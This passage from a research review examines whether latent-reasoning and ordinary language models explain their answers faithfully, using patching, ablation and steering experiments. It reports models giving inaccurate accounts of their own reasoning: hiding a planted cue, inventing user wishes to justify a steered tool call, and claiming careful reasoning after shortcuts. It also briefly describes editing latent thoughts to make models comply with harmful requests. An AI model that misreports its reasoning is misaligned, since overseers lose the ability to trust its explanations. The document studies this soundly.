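Coconut's collapse on arithmetic could also have more than one cause. Removing the thoughts takes away their content, but also six positions where the model could compute, and leaves it with a format it hasn't been trained on. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, the filler-token control's accuracy fell from 26.8% to 3.9%, although its fillers never carried a state from one step to the next. So a fall in accuracy shows that the model needs something at those positions, but not that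 each thought holds a reasoning step.

### Putting the thoughts back

Removing latent thoughts can also understate their role, because a model without them may reach the answer by a backup pathway. The recovery score measures their influence when they are present. It compares how far the output probabilities diverge from those of the original run before and after the researchers restore the original states. A score of 1 means full recovery of the original output, and 0 means none. The researchers average the divergence over the answer's tokens, excluding fixed formatting such as "The answer is:".

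For Coconut on arithmetic, the average divergence was 10.157 on the partner problem and 3.165 after the researchers restored all six thoughts, so the recovery score is 1 − 3.165/10.157, or about 0.69. Restoring the states over the question instead gives 0.52. On the graph puzzles, the scores are 0.07 for the thoughts and 0.90 for the question. Aswal and colleagues describe the thoughts as the best site for CODI's arithmetic too, but the divergences they list give scores of 0.48 for the thoughts and 0.60 for the question.

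The scores for single thoughts help test a claim like "the third thought settled it". In Coconut, restoring any one of the first three thoughts by itself recovers about 0.4, while the fifth recovers 0.21 and the last 0.07. These add up to far more than 0.69, so the thoughts must overlap in what they carry, perhaps because restoring an early one also repairs the later ones that the model computes from it. On a typical arithmetic problem, Coconut could therefore truthfully say that the third thought mattered, but not that it settled the answer.

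The team also looked for the part of each thought that has the influence. At each thought position, they calculated how a small change in every direction would affect the model's error on each problem, and kept the few directions that accounted for 95% of this sensitivity. With those directions as the columns of a matrix B, they rescaled the thought's share along them:

$$h \leftarrow h + (\alpha - 1)\,B B^{\top} h$$

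Setting α to 0 removes that share, and values above 1 amplify it. GPT-2's hidden states have 768 numbers, and on arithmetic the method kept an average of 127 directions for Coconut and 36 for CODI. Removing them cut Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 34.6%. CODI's accuracy fell from 41.8% to 35.7%, compared with 41.6% for the random control. The influence is therefore concentrated in the directions the method kept, though the evidence is much stronger for Coconut. The method finds directions the model is sensitive to but doesn't show what they mean, so it can't be used to check whether they hold the steps that a model reports.

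Such tests can mislead because damaging a latent thought can ruin the answer even when the model doesn't need that thought. Removing the altered-schedule model's sensitive directions cut its accuracy from 30.8% to 9.9%, but removing its latent thoughts altogether raised its accuracy to 39.1%.

On the graph puzzles, removing the sensitive directions changed almost nothing. Amplifying them a hundredfold changed 34.4% of Coconut's answers, compared with 1.2% for random directions. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the use of latent thoughts is a matter of degree. That fairly describes what the thoughts can do. But a model's report is about an ordinary run, where the thoughts probably have very little influence, since even a tenfold amplification changed only 0.2% of answers.

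### Do the thoughts hold the expected steps?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found the same split between tasks with a different method. They cut the latent phase short after zero to five thoughts and checked when the model's answer matched the one it gave after all six. On ProsQA and PrOntoQA (an easier set of puzzles of the same kind), Coconut and CODI rarely needed any latent thoughts, while models that wrote out their steps needed 47% to 98% of them. On arithmetic, every model needed at least some of its steps.

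They also trained each model to answer in three ways (directly, after written steps, and after latent thoughts), so that all three methods had the same training. On the puzzles, latent thoughts then made no difference to Coconut's accuracy and changed CODI's by at most 0.4 points. More surprisingly, they hardly helped on arithmetic either. Only the GPT-2 version of CODI gained noticeably over answering directly (5.9 points). The other three models ranged from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 2.4. So a model's dependence on latent thoughts comes partly from its training. A model may fail without them because it never learned to answer directly.

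The ordinary versions of Coconut and CODI depend on their latent thoughts for arithmetic, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for the expected steps in those thoughts. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When they applied the logit lens to Coconut's latent thoughts, the top readout was 30 at one position, 40 three positions later, and 70 at the end.

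A search program checked this at scale by working backwards from the final answer, looking for each number that a step needs among the ten highest-scoring tokens at earlier positions. It found a complete, valid chain of steps for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model. It found chains taken from other problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so the readouts don't contain just any chain.

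The upper figure depends on generous counting. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the search found the dataset's own solution for 54% of correct answers. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and letting the search take numbers from the question raised it to 93%. In the other three models, when the search couldn't take numbers from the question, it found a chain for only 8% to 17% of correct answers, because these models' readouts generally contain the results of steps but not the numbers that went into them. The search also found a correct chain for 24% to 36% of wrong answers, and in those cases the model evidently didn't follow the chain to the end.

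Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They strengthened it by changing one number in the question and checking whether the readout changed to match. If Carmen solves 4 crosswords, for example, the 30 should become 40. They made three such changes for each step. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, 93% of correct answers had a full chain in which every step passed at least one check, and 67% had one in which every step passed all three. This is good evidence for the earlier diagram's arrow from the question to the latent step, but it doesn't test the arrow from the latent step to the answer. Accuracy on arithmetic depends on the thoughts, and the thoughts contain readable steps, but the model could still be using something else in them.

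*SCIT* (2026) comes closer to testing that second arrow. It gave the GPT-2 version of CODI short problems about balls, books and coins, and patched the attention cache at the sixth latent step, which later positions read. When the patch came from a run matching a changed version of the problem, the model gave the changed version's answer in about 97% of completions. A patch from a random source produced that answer in 1.7% of completions and kept the original answer in only 2.3%. Patching the hidden state as well as the cache did not increase the effect. This is strong evidence that the content of a latent step can decide an answer. But the sixth step is the last, so the model may already have worked out the answer and stored it there, in which case the patch transferred the answer rather than an intermediate step.

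### Which thought matters, and to what?

Li, Bai and colleagues set one latent thought at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2, Llama and Qwen3 4B. On GSM8k, this changed 10% to 20% of answers, or more, in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it mostly changed less than 10%. Zeroing one of the middle thoughts often had the largest effect. Coconut models were generally more sensitive than CODI models, and models built on stronger base models were less sensitive.

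They also measured how changing one thought affects the answer the model would give if it stopped at a later thought. In models that write out their steps, each step mostly influenced the next one. In latent-reasoning models, much of the influence skipped over intermediate thoughts, and in Coconut it often went straight from an early thought to the last. This matters for reports because a typical explanation describes a chain in which each result is used to work out the next. A latent-reasoning model might name the right steps and still be wrong about which steps influenced which.

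A model's report of when it settled on an answer would be even harder to check. For yes-or-no questions, Li, Bai and colleagues estimated how much the model still supported both answers at each thought. When they scored the two answers in a fixed template, the model seemed to favour one strongly from the start. When they fed the thought into a separate prompt and read off the next word, both answers kept substantial support until the last step. A report of "I was undecided until the end" would conflict with the first measurement but agree with the second.

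In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic, describing early latent thoughts as "causal hubs" that researchers can steer. Small edits that pushed an early thought towards a chosen answer changed 21.5% to 24.1% of answers. But the researchers designed those edits to favour that answer, so the result shows that changing the thought can change the answer, not that the thought held a particular reasoning step. Keeping the first thought also had only a modest effect for a causal hub. Removing every latent thought changed just 10.7% of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%.

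Chang and colleagues' transplant test is closer to what checking a model's reports would require. They moved a whole sequence of latent thoughts from one problem into another and looked for a shift towards the first problem's answer. Only 2.5% of answers changed, compared with 95% when they transplanted written reasoning. They interpret the result as the transfer of a plan, because 48.3% of latent transplants moved the model towards the first problem's answer, compared with 30% for written reasoning. This is weak support, since random shifts might produce a similar share.

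### Latent thoughts about images

Some models that handle both images and text also use latent thoughts, which are meant to work like mental pictures. They are trained to make each latent thought resemble the encoding of a helpful image, usually an enlarged part of the original. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four such models by replacing their latent thoughts with zeros, random noise or the encoding of part of an unrelated image, or by skipping them. For every model and on both main benchmarks, at least one of these replacements kept accuracy within two percentage points of normal.

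They argue that if even one way of replacing a model's latent thoughts doesn't lower its accuracy, the model doesn't need those thoughts to reach that accuracy. The argument is sound, and it guards against drawing the wrong conclusion from a single type of edit. One version of a model called Monet normally scored 76% on questions from VisCoT, a set of images with the relevant region marked. It scored 41% when zeros replaced its latent thoughts, which looks like heavy dependence, but 78% when it skipped them. The model didn't need the thoughts, and its score fell because the zeros disrupted it.

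Accuracy on VisCoT barely changed either when the researchers supplied better latent thoughts, in the form of encodings of the correct image region. They suspected the training data was the cause, because a model doesn't need to learn to use a latent thought that only repeats part of an image already in its input. So they retrained one of the models, LanteRn, on images with the relevant region blacked out, which left the latent thoughts as the only source of that information. The retrained model scored 75% with correct latent thoughts and 59% to 61% with uninformative ones.

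The next task required some imagination. The model saw a Tetris-like shape before and after a rotation, and had to choose which of four pictures showed another shape rotated in the same way. The correct latent thoughts illustrated the rotation. The model got 86% right when given these thoughts, but only about 25%, the same as guessing, when they were replaced with noise or zeros. When it had to produce its own latent thoughts, it got 33%, barely better than the 30% it got with thoughts taken from an unrelated example. Its own thoughts were nearly all alike, whatever the image. If this model said it had pictured the shape turning, it would be describing a step that it can use when supplied but can hardly perform itself.

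### Why the studies disagree

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, draw the most negative conclusion, calling Coconut's latent thoughts "uninterpretable placeholders". They trained Coconut versions of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then swapped latent thoughts between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The accuracy of the Llama 3 8B version went from 60.9% to 61.0%. When they swapped written reasoning instead, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. In another test, they tried to get models to comply with harmful requests. Editing the latent thoughts worked at most 9.6% of the time, compared with up to 57.9% for editing written reasoning, though the two rates were close for the Qwen model.

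The choice of task explains much of the conflict with the arithmetic results. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that latent thoughts are rarely needed, and tested the exchange on exam questions that often depend on recalling a fact. The models therefore had little need for latent thoughts in either training or testing. The study is good evidence that Coconut's training can produce latent thoughts that the model doesn't use, but it provides little evidence about models trained and tested on arithmetic.

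Accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change. In the Llama 3 8B version, the exchange altered 17.9% of answers, but it corrected about as many as it made wrong. So the latent thoughts had some influence on the answers, even if it didn't improve accuracy. Viveiros and colleagues report mostly accuracies, so their results may hide similar changes, but this concern doesn't apply to Coconut on the graph puzzles, where only one answer in 500 went from right to wrong.

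Zhang and colleagues also report that Coconut relies heavily on shortcuts, such as a bias in which answer option is correct, or a passage that is related to the answer without stating it. This is separate from whether the latent thoughts matter, because a model could use its latent thoughts to take a shortcut. A report that it had reasoned carefully would then be false, even though the latent thoughts had determined the answer.

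Model size may account for some of the remaining differences. Removing all latent thoughts lowered GPT-2 Coconut's arithmetic score by 28 points, but changed only about a tenth of answers in Chang and colleagues' experiments, which included models of up to 8 billion parameters. That fits Li, Bai and colleagues' finding that stronger base models are less sensitive. A capable model may be able to do these sums in a single pass. If so, a large latent-reasoning model's latent thoughts would matter only on harder problems, and we can't assume that results from GPT-2 carry over to it.

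### How to test a report from such a model

Two searches of the preprint literature found no study in which researchers asked a latent-reasoning model for an account of its reasoning and then intervened on the steps in that account. Such a study may exist elsewhere. Everything needed to run one is available, and Carmen's puzzles would make a good test because their intermediate results are known.

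The first obstacle is getting a model to report on its reasoning at all. The GPT-2 models in these studies learned to answer one type of problem, not to discuss it. Researchers would need a larger model that can still hold a conversation after its latent training. They should avoid training it to explain sums it has done in latent thoughts, because it would learn to recite the standard solution.

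They would then keep only problems the model answers correctly with its latent thoughts and incorrectly without them. Suppose the model answers 70 on Carmen's problem and reports that it calculated 30 minutes for crosswords and 40 minutes for sudokus, then added them. Any pupil could give that account from the question alone, so it isn't yet evidence of how the model reached its answer.

The researchers use separate practice problems to find which latent thought holds the crossword total, and they fix that choice before the test. They shouldn't assume that the second step in the model's report is the second latent thought. In their GPT-2 version of CODI, Aswal and colleagues could read a correct intermediate result at every other latent position in 70% to 75% of problems, but at the positions in between in under 1%. The Llama version didn't show this regular pattern.

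Next the researchers need a donor problem, such as one where Carmen solves 6 crosswords and 10 sudokus, which gives 60 for the crosswords, 50 for the sudokus and 110 overall. In the original run, they replace only the thought that holds 30 with the donor's thought that holds 60, then let the model compute its later thoughts as usual. If the report was true, the model should add 60 to the original 40 and answer 100. An answer of 110 would mean that the copied thought carried more than the crossword total. Any other new number would count as disruption, as under Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's flip-to-target rule. Both puzzle counts must differ in the donor because, if only the crosswords changed, the donor's own answer would also be 100, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the patch had carried the step or the answer.

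A matched control can use a donor problem in which Carmen spends 6 minutes on each of 5 crosswords. The total is again 30, so the answer should stay at 70. If the answer changes, the patch is causing damage unrelated to the step.

After each of these edits, the researchers ask the model how it got its answer.

| Edit | Expected answer | Report that draws on the latent thought | Report worked out from the text |
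|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 and 40 | 30 and 40 |
| 30 replaced with 60 | 100 | 60 and 40 | 30 and 40, or 60 and 40 by subtraction |
| 30 replaced with 60, answer written in as 70 | Fixed at 70 | 60 and 40 | 30 and 40 |
| No edit to thoughts, answer written in as 100 | Fixed at 100 | 30 and 40 | 30 and 40, or 60 and 40 by subtraction |
| 30 replaced with another problem's 30 | 70 | 30 and 40 | 30 and 40 |

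The third row is the most informative, because the question and the written answer both point to 30. If the model reports 60 much more often than it does after the control edit, it must be using the altered thought or something computed from it. The fourth row shows how often a model with intact latent thoughts reaches 60 by subtracting 40 from 100.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane ran a standard test of written explanations on the same problems as their causal test to measure the gap between the two. A similar pairing would be useful here. Researchers could change the 3 in the question to a 6 and check whether the model reports 60, which would show only that it can read and multiply. If the model passes this test but fails the patching test, it is reconstructing its report from the question.

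That may well be the usual result, because Coconut and CODI train latent thoughts to lead to the right text or the right answer, and neither method trains the model to describe them. The answer could then change to 100 while the report still listed 30 and 40. Such a report would be correct in most ordinary runs, but it wouldn't help when the model had computed something other than the obvious sum.

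## Does an explanation draw on the states that produced the answer?

Eftekharizadeh looked for evidence that an ordinary model's explanation uses the states that produced its answer, in cases where a sentence in the prompt had pushed the model towards a wrong option. Three methods each gave a number that looked like evidence, but in the three main models, none of the numbers still did once checked against a control designed for it.

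### A cause that explanations leave out

Eftekharizadeh put the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)" before each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. X was always a wrong option. This cue raised the rate of choosing X by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 65.0 in Qwen3-8B and 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B, all small open models.

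The prompt then continued "Why did you choose (X)? Because", and each model completed the sentence. The explanation attributed the answer to the expert in 1.75% of cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 6.43% for Qwen3-8B and 0.43% for Llama-3.2-3B.

These omissions could occur because the computation that writes the explanation doesn't use the cue, or because it uses the cue without naming it. For example, it might argue more confidently for X because an expert supposedly chose it. The text would look the same in both cases, so Eftekharizadeh examined the hidden states.

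Eftekharizadeh held the written answer fixed at X and changed only the option named by the expert in the cue, from X to another wrong option X′. This design has two weaknesses. Changing the cue also changes whether the expert agrees with the written answer, so the model could be responding to the disagreement and not to the particular option. Also, on questions where the model had not followed the cue, the prompt asks it to justify an answer it never chose.

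Small edits rarely change the wording of an explanation, so the main measure uses the probabilities for its first token. It expresses the effect of an edit as a fraction of the effect of changing the cue itself:

$$\Delta = \frac{\langle p^{*} - p,\; u\rangle}{\langle p_{X'} - p,\; u\rangle}$$

Here $p$ contains the probabilities with the original cue, $p^{*}$ those after the edit, and $p_{X'}$ those when the prompt names X′. The vector $u$ contains the difference in each token's log probability between the two cues, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. A value of 1 means the edit moved the explanation as far towards X′ as rewriting the cue does, and 0 means no movement in that direction.

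### Which components carry the cue?

The first method tests the model's components, such as its attention heads, one at a time to see whether a few of them account for most of the cue's effect. In an earlier experiment with a different kind of cue, 24 of the 476 components in Qwen3-1.7B recovered 91% of the effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kinds in the same layers. For the explanation, the top 24 recovered 2.42 times as much as random ones, which suggests that a similarly small part of the model carries the cue into the explanation.

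Some components matter for almost anything a model writes. They would rank highly here even if they carried no information about the cue, especially since changing the cue had only a small effect on the explanation's first token. Eftekharizadeh therefore set two requirements for a separate set of questions. The top components had to recover at least twice as much as the random ones, and the average effect had to be at least twice its standard deviation. The ratios were 1.85 and 0.57, so the method failed both requirements.

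A second check used the answer, which the cue certainly affected. When Eftekharizadeh scored the whole sequence instead of a single position, the ratio fell from 2.85 to 1.28, and one random component reproduced 104% of the effect. So this kind of scoring can miss a real pathway. Neither the 2.42 result nor its failure to hold up is good evidence about whether the explanation uses the cue.

### Splitting a patching effect into two parts

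The next method copied hidden states from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained. With Qwen3-1.7B and 40 questions, copying states from a run with the true cue moved the explanation's probabilities by 0.194 on the Δ scale, about a fifth of the effect of changing the cue. On its own, this result would suggest that the explanation uses the information about the cue in the copied states.

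States from a run in which the expert named X′ moved them by 0.189. If the patch had carried the identity of the named option, the second donor should have pushed the explanation much further towards X′ than the first. Eftekharizadeh separates what the two donors have in common from what differs between them:

$$G = \frac{\Delta_X + \Delta_{X'}}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{\Delta_{X'} - \Delta_X}{2}$$

The generic part, G, is the effect of patching in states from either run, and the specific part, C, is the effect of which option the expert named. Here G is (0.194 + 0.189)/2, or about 0.192, and C is (0.189 − 0.194)/2, or about −0.003, so almost all of the apparent transfer was generic.

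It also came largely from misaligned tokens. Removing the cue sentence shifts every later token to an earlier position, so the patch had placed states from the cue's words onto words in the question. Eftekharizadeh fixed this by replacing the cue with a neutral sentence of the same length, in which the expert "did not conclude what the answer is". The specific part was then −0.0009, with a 95% interval from −0.020 to 0.011. The generic part also shrank, to −0.005, with an interval that included zero.

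A third version used a donor run in which the expert recommended an option that didn't exist. Its generic part was −0.053, about ten times as large as with the neutral sentence, and its interval excluded zero. But the specific part was only 0.001. An absurd recommendation evidently disrupts the model enough to produce a clear patching effect that doesn't depend on which option the expert named. A researcher who used only this donor and reported a single number could easily have mistaken the effect for communication between the answer and the explanation.

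### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

The third method looks for the cue's identity in the hidden states and edits only that. For each question, Eftekharizadeh recorded the state at the last token before the answer under both cues, and subtracted one from the other. If $\beta_c$ is the contribution of a cue that names option $c$, the difference for question $i$ is

$$d_i = h_i(X') - h_i(X) = \beta_{X'} - \beta_X + \text{noise}$$

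Everything specific to the question cancels out. With enough questions, one can solve for a vector $\beta_X$ for each option X, and the direction from X to X′ is $\beta_{X'} - \beta_X$ scaled to length 1. An earlier attempt to use one direction for all questions failed because the cue can name up to seven options, and the change from A to C needn't resemble the change from B to F.

The fit explained 94% to 97% of the variation in the differences on questions not used for fitting. Eftekharizadeh then edited the states in two ways while the model processed the explanation prompt. One edit erased the state's component along the direction, and the other replaced that component with its value from the run with the other cue.

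| Model | Variation explained | Δ after erasing | Δ after replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 94% | 0.0000 | −0.0002 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 0.0000 | 0.0001 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | 0.0028 | 0.0000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 94% | −0.0006 | 0.0005 |

Qwen3-1.7B showed no measurable effect to explain. In Qwen3-8B, the effect of the replacement was statistically distinguishable from zero, but it was about 0.01% as large as the effect of changing the cue.

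The most persuasive result came from Llama-3.2-3B. Erasing the direction had an effect of 0.0028, with an interval from 0.0022 to 0.0035. This was clearly larger than the effect of erasing random directions drawn to match the usual spread of the model's states, and many researchers would have run no further tests.

In the stricter control, Eftekharizadeh randomly relabelled the options for each question used in the fit but kept the states and the arithmetic the same. A difference that came from changing A to C might then be treated as a change from B to F. Across three random relabellings, the resulting directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the original effect. Most of what had looked like an effect of the cue's identity therefore did not depend on fitting with the correct identities.

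A random direction shows the effect of editing an arbitrary part of the state, while the scrambled fit shows the effect of editing a part that the fitting procedure tends to find regardless of the labels. The scrambled fit serves a similar purpose to the input-only classifiers in Singh and colleagues' work on introspection.

The control is imperfect. Scrambling each question separately links many more pairs of options than the real data do, so the two fits differ in more than their labels. The scrambled directions also come from real differences between cues, so erasing them may remove some information about which option the expert named. The test could therefore be somewhat too strict. Even so, anyone who wants to interpret the 0.0028 as use of the cue's identity needs to justify that interpretation.

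Comparing the two Llama models shows that how easily a cue can be recovered from hidden states is a poor guide to how much the model uses it. The cue was almost exactly as easy to recover in the 1B model as in the 3B model, but it moved the 1B model's answers by only 29.7 points, less than half as much as the 3B model's.

### How large was each edit?

Erasing a direction from a hidden state removes only as much as the state has along it, so erasing two directions of the same length can change the state by different amounts. For example, if the state is (3, 4), erasing the length-1 direction (1, 0) removes 3 units and erasing (0, 1), also of length 1, removes 4. Erasing (0.8, −0.6), which has length 1 too, removes nothing, because 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0.

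Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the edits that the model actually received. For a direction $v$, these are

$$m_{\text{erase}} = |\langle h, v\rangle|, \qquad m_{\text{replace}} = |\langle h(X') - h(X),\, v\rangle|$$

For erasing in Llama-3.2-3B, the typical scrambled edit was 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the real one, so larger disturbances don't explain why the scrambled directions reproduced the effect. In Qwen3-8B, the scrambled edits were 1.5 to 1.7 times as large as the real ones and the random edits were more than three times as large, so a strong effect from those controls is weaker evidence.

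The audit matters most for the one result that passed. Eftekharizadeh required the real direction's effect to be distinguishable from zero and the control's effect to be reliably less than half as large. The control also had to stay within 10% of the effect of changing the cue. Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh added after the other three models, met all these conditions when the edit replaced the cue's share of the state. Its effect of 0.00047 passed against both controls and in all three repetitions.

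But the real edits were much larger than the control edits, so the real direction may have had more effect just because it changed the state more. The scrambled edits were only 0.36 to 0.39 times as large as the real ones, and the random edits were about 0.08 times as large. The scrambled edits produced 16% to 23% of the real effect. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, which they may not, scrambled edits as large as the real ones would have produced roughly half the real effect, close to the limit for failing.

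Eftekharizadeh didn't adjust the result afterwards and reports it as a pass with a confound. That seems right, since changing the rule after seeing which models passed would defeat the purpose of fixing it in advance. The same model's results also show why the final questions should be separate from the ones used to prepare the test. Erasing the direction had an effect distinguishable from zero on a preparatory set (0.0018) but not on the final set (−0.0006).

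### Why a failed test means "not established"

These results don't rule out that explanations have access to the causes of answers. The third method changed only one direction at one position, in layer 2 or 3. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer by how well the cue could be recovered there. This favours early layers, where the state still closely resembles the words of the prompt. The explanation could draw on a later layer, several positions together, or a format that no single direction captures.

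The cue's influence could also bypass the edited position. The cue sentence remains in the prompt, and attention can carry information from its tokens straight to the explanation. The scale measures each edit against the change in the explanation's probabilities when the cue is rewritten, and the largest edit in any of the four models produced less than 0.3% of that change. Nearly all of the cue's influence on the explanation must therefore have taken a route the edit didn't reach. The model may have read the prompt afresh, which would count as reconstruction, or the explanation may have drawn on other states involved in the answer.

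The tests also had limited power to detect changes in the text of the generated explanations. In Qwen3-1.7B, 1,126 of 1,164 comparisons of this text showed exactly zero effect, because the edits were too weak to change which token the model ranked highest. Eftekharizadeh confirmed that a much larger edit could change the text, but kept the original strength for the experiment.

A sensible next experiment would use a cause that no longer appears in the text when the model explains itself. An intermediate step such as "spider" would suit this better than an expert's opinion, although the model could still infer the step from the question.

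### Do answers and explanations depend on the same places?

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, map which hidden states matter for an answer and which matter for its explanation, then score how similar the two maps are.

To make a map, they replace some words in the question so that the correct answer changes. They then restore one original hidden state at a time and measure how much of the original output's probability returns:

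$$C_{i,\ell} = p_{\text{restored}(i,\ell)}(y) - p_{\text{altered}}(y)$$

Here $i$ is the position, $\ell$ the layer and $y$ the output, which is either the answer or the explanation. For an explanation, they average over its tokens. The score, Causal Faithfulness, is the cosine similarity of the two maps:

$$\text{CaF} = \frac{\langle C_{\text{answer}},\, C_{\text{explanation}}\rangle}{\lVert C_{\text{answer}}\rVert\,\lVert C_{\text{explanation}}\rVert}$$

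The score depends on the pattern of the effects, not their size. If three states have effects of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 on the answer and 0.3, 0.1 and 0 on the explanation, the score is 1.

The experiment replaced words instead of adding random noise because noise can disrupt the model's understanding of the task. Adding noise to a question about whether a statement made sense led a small Gemma 2 model to give both answers similar probabilities. Replacing words made it favor the other answer, as it should.

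Yeo and colleagues tested six Gemma 2 models on three tasks, with 100 questions per task. Scores ranged from −0.06 for the smallest base model to 0.51 for the largest chat model, both on the task about whether statements make sense. Chat models scored higher than base models of the same size in all nine comparisons, and Yeo and colleagues conclude that the chat models' explanations are more faithful. But the base models saw three worked examples in their prompts and the chat models saw none, so training wasn't the only difference. The base model that scored −0.06 answered 52% of those questions correctly, so its answers may have had no consistent basis for it to explain.

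Even a high score wouldn't show that an explanation draws on the states that produced the answer. Suppose a model answers the spider question, then generates its explanation by processing the question again. Both outputs will depend heavily on the states at "spins webs", so their maps will look alike. The score measures whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same positions, and they would also do so if the explanation were a good reconstruction from the question.

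The score would be more informative if researchers also computed it for some other output. They could ask the model to summarize the question, or to explain somebody else's answer, and measure how similar the map for that output is to the map for the model's own answer. If the model's explanation of its own answer scored no higher, the similarity would be generic in Eftekharizadeh's sense. Yeo and colleagues didn't include such a comparison.

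One pattern in the results mildly suggests that the model goes back to the same words when it explains its answer but processes them differently. Averaging the maps over layers, which leaves only which tokens mattered, gave higher scores than averaging over tokens in 17 of 18 cases. The difference could also come from the arithmetic, since the two kinds of map have different lengths.

### What reasons follow when steering changes a decision?

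An explanation can also depend on the state behind a decision and still give false reasons for it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, that write out their reasoning before deciding whether to call a tool, such as a weather service. This reasoning comes before the action instead of explaining it afterwards, but it raises the same question about where the stated reasons come from.

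A probe could predict from hidden states whether a model would call a tool, before the model had written any reasoning. Given one run that ended in a tool call and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly more than 90% of the time for both models on two sets of tasks. The team then took the difference between the mean hidden states of the two kinds of run and used it to steer the models towards or away from calling a tool. At the highest strengths, steering changed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the task and the steering direction.

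In one case, the user wrote "play baby Shark", and the only tool available set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally reasoned that it could not play a song and replied accordingly. When the model was steered towards tool use, its reasoning included the same problem but then rationalized setting the volume to 100 as what the user wanted.

Two other language models compared the steered reasoning with the original and sorted the changes into categories. On one task set, they agreed on the category for 58 cases where steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. They classified 53 of these as inventing facts, default values or user wishes to support the call, and the other five as acknowledging an obstacle but dismissing it on weak grounds. When steering away from tools flipped the decision, the most common change was instead much longer hesitation, which appeared in 18 of 27 cases.

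Esakkiraja and colleagues take this as evidence that the models can decide first and rationalize afterwards. The steering results support that less directly than they seem to. The team kept adding the direction while the model wrote, so the steering could have altered the reasoning along the way, without an early decision controlling it. Editing only the states before the first word of reasoning would distinguish between these two explanations.

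A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect. A stronger control would use a direction fitted to runs with shuffled "tool" and "no tool" labels, to test whether the fitting procedure finds influential directions even when the labels are meaningless.

Whatever the timing, altering the hidden state caused the model to argue for setting the volume to 100, and that argument was a false explanation of why it called the tool.

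### Can a model hold the right information and misread it?

Explanations might also go wrong because the model misreads its own states. The evidence for this comes from one-word judgments, so it applies to explanations only by analogy. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

One task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock scored both the models' answers and probes of their hidden states with a measure of discrimination,

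$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC})$$

where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, and $z$ converts that probability into standard deviations of a normal curve. Guessing gives 0, and a negative value means that the model tends to rank false statements as truer. With this many statements, the maximum was 4.54.

Probes reached that maximum in the base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, while the models' answers scored 0.80 and −0.88, respectively. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, their scores rose to 3.36 and 4.54. The information was therefore decodable before fine-tuning, but OLMo's answers made little use of it and Apertus's went against it.

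To find out what had changed, Laubrock first stitched the two versions together, taking the lower layers from one and the upper layers from the other. Apertus still scored 4.15 with the first 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, but it scored −0.94 with the first 16 from the base model. The improvement therefore depended mostly on the 9th through 16th layers. Stitching locates the weights that matter, but a hybrid can behave unlike either original model, and in another task one scored clearly worse than both.

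Laubrock then patched states from the fine-tuned model into the base model to find which positions accounted for the improvement. At layer 16, patching the positions after the statement, where the model prepares its answer, raised Apertus from −0.87 to 4.15 and OLMo 2 from 0.63 to 3.26. Patching the positions of the statement itself had no effect in Apertus and a partial effect in OLMo 2. So by the middle of the network, most of the difference between the two versions lay at the positions after the statement.

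In OLMo 2, fine-tuning largely changed how the statement was represented rather than how it was read, and the base model could use the new representation. At layer 12, the fine-tuned states of the statement alone transferred 82% of the improvement, even though every later layer belonged to the base model. A test at layer 16 alone would have missed most of this effect.

When a model explains its answer, it may use the states that produced the answer correctly, misinterpret them, or ignore them. Patching the states at the positions where the model prepares its explanation, separately from those where it worked out its answer, could help show where an error arises.

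Fine-tuning may correct misreading. Laubrock added 1,994 examples to OLMo 2's fine-tuning data, each a question about whether a person or an AI had written a news article, paired with the correct answer. The model's score on new articles rose from −0.30 without these examples to 4.28 with them, but its score on short chat messages fell to −0.58. Signs of AI authorship in news tended to indicate human authorship in chats, and the model's answers about chats closely tracked the output of a probe that Laubrock had fitted to news. Training a model to report what it represents can therefore work well on the kind of text used in training but lead to wrong answers on other kinds.

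## Can a model learn to predict what an intervention on it would do?

Researchers can measure exactly how patching a hidden state changes a model's output, so they can ask the model to predict the change and mark its prediction right or wrong. They can't mark a free-form account of its reasoning this way. They can also train models on the measured changes. Models with this training predict the effects of interventions far better than models without it, but their correct predictions are weaker evidence that they consulted their own states.

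### Patching outcomes as training labels

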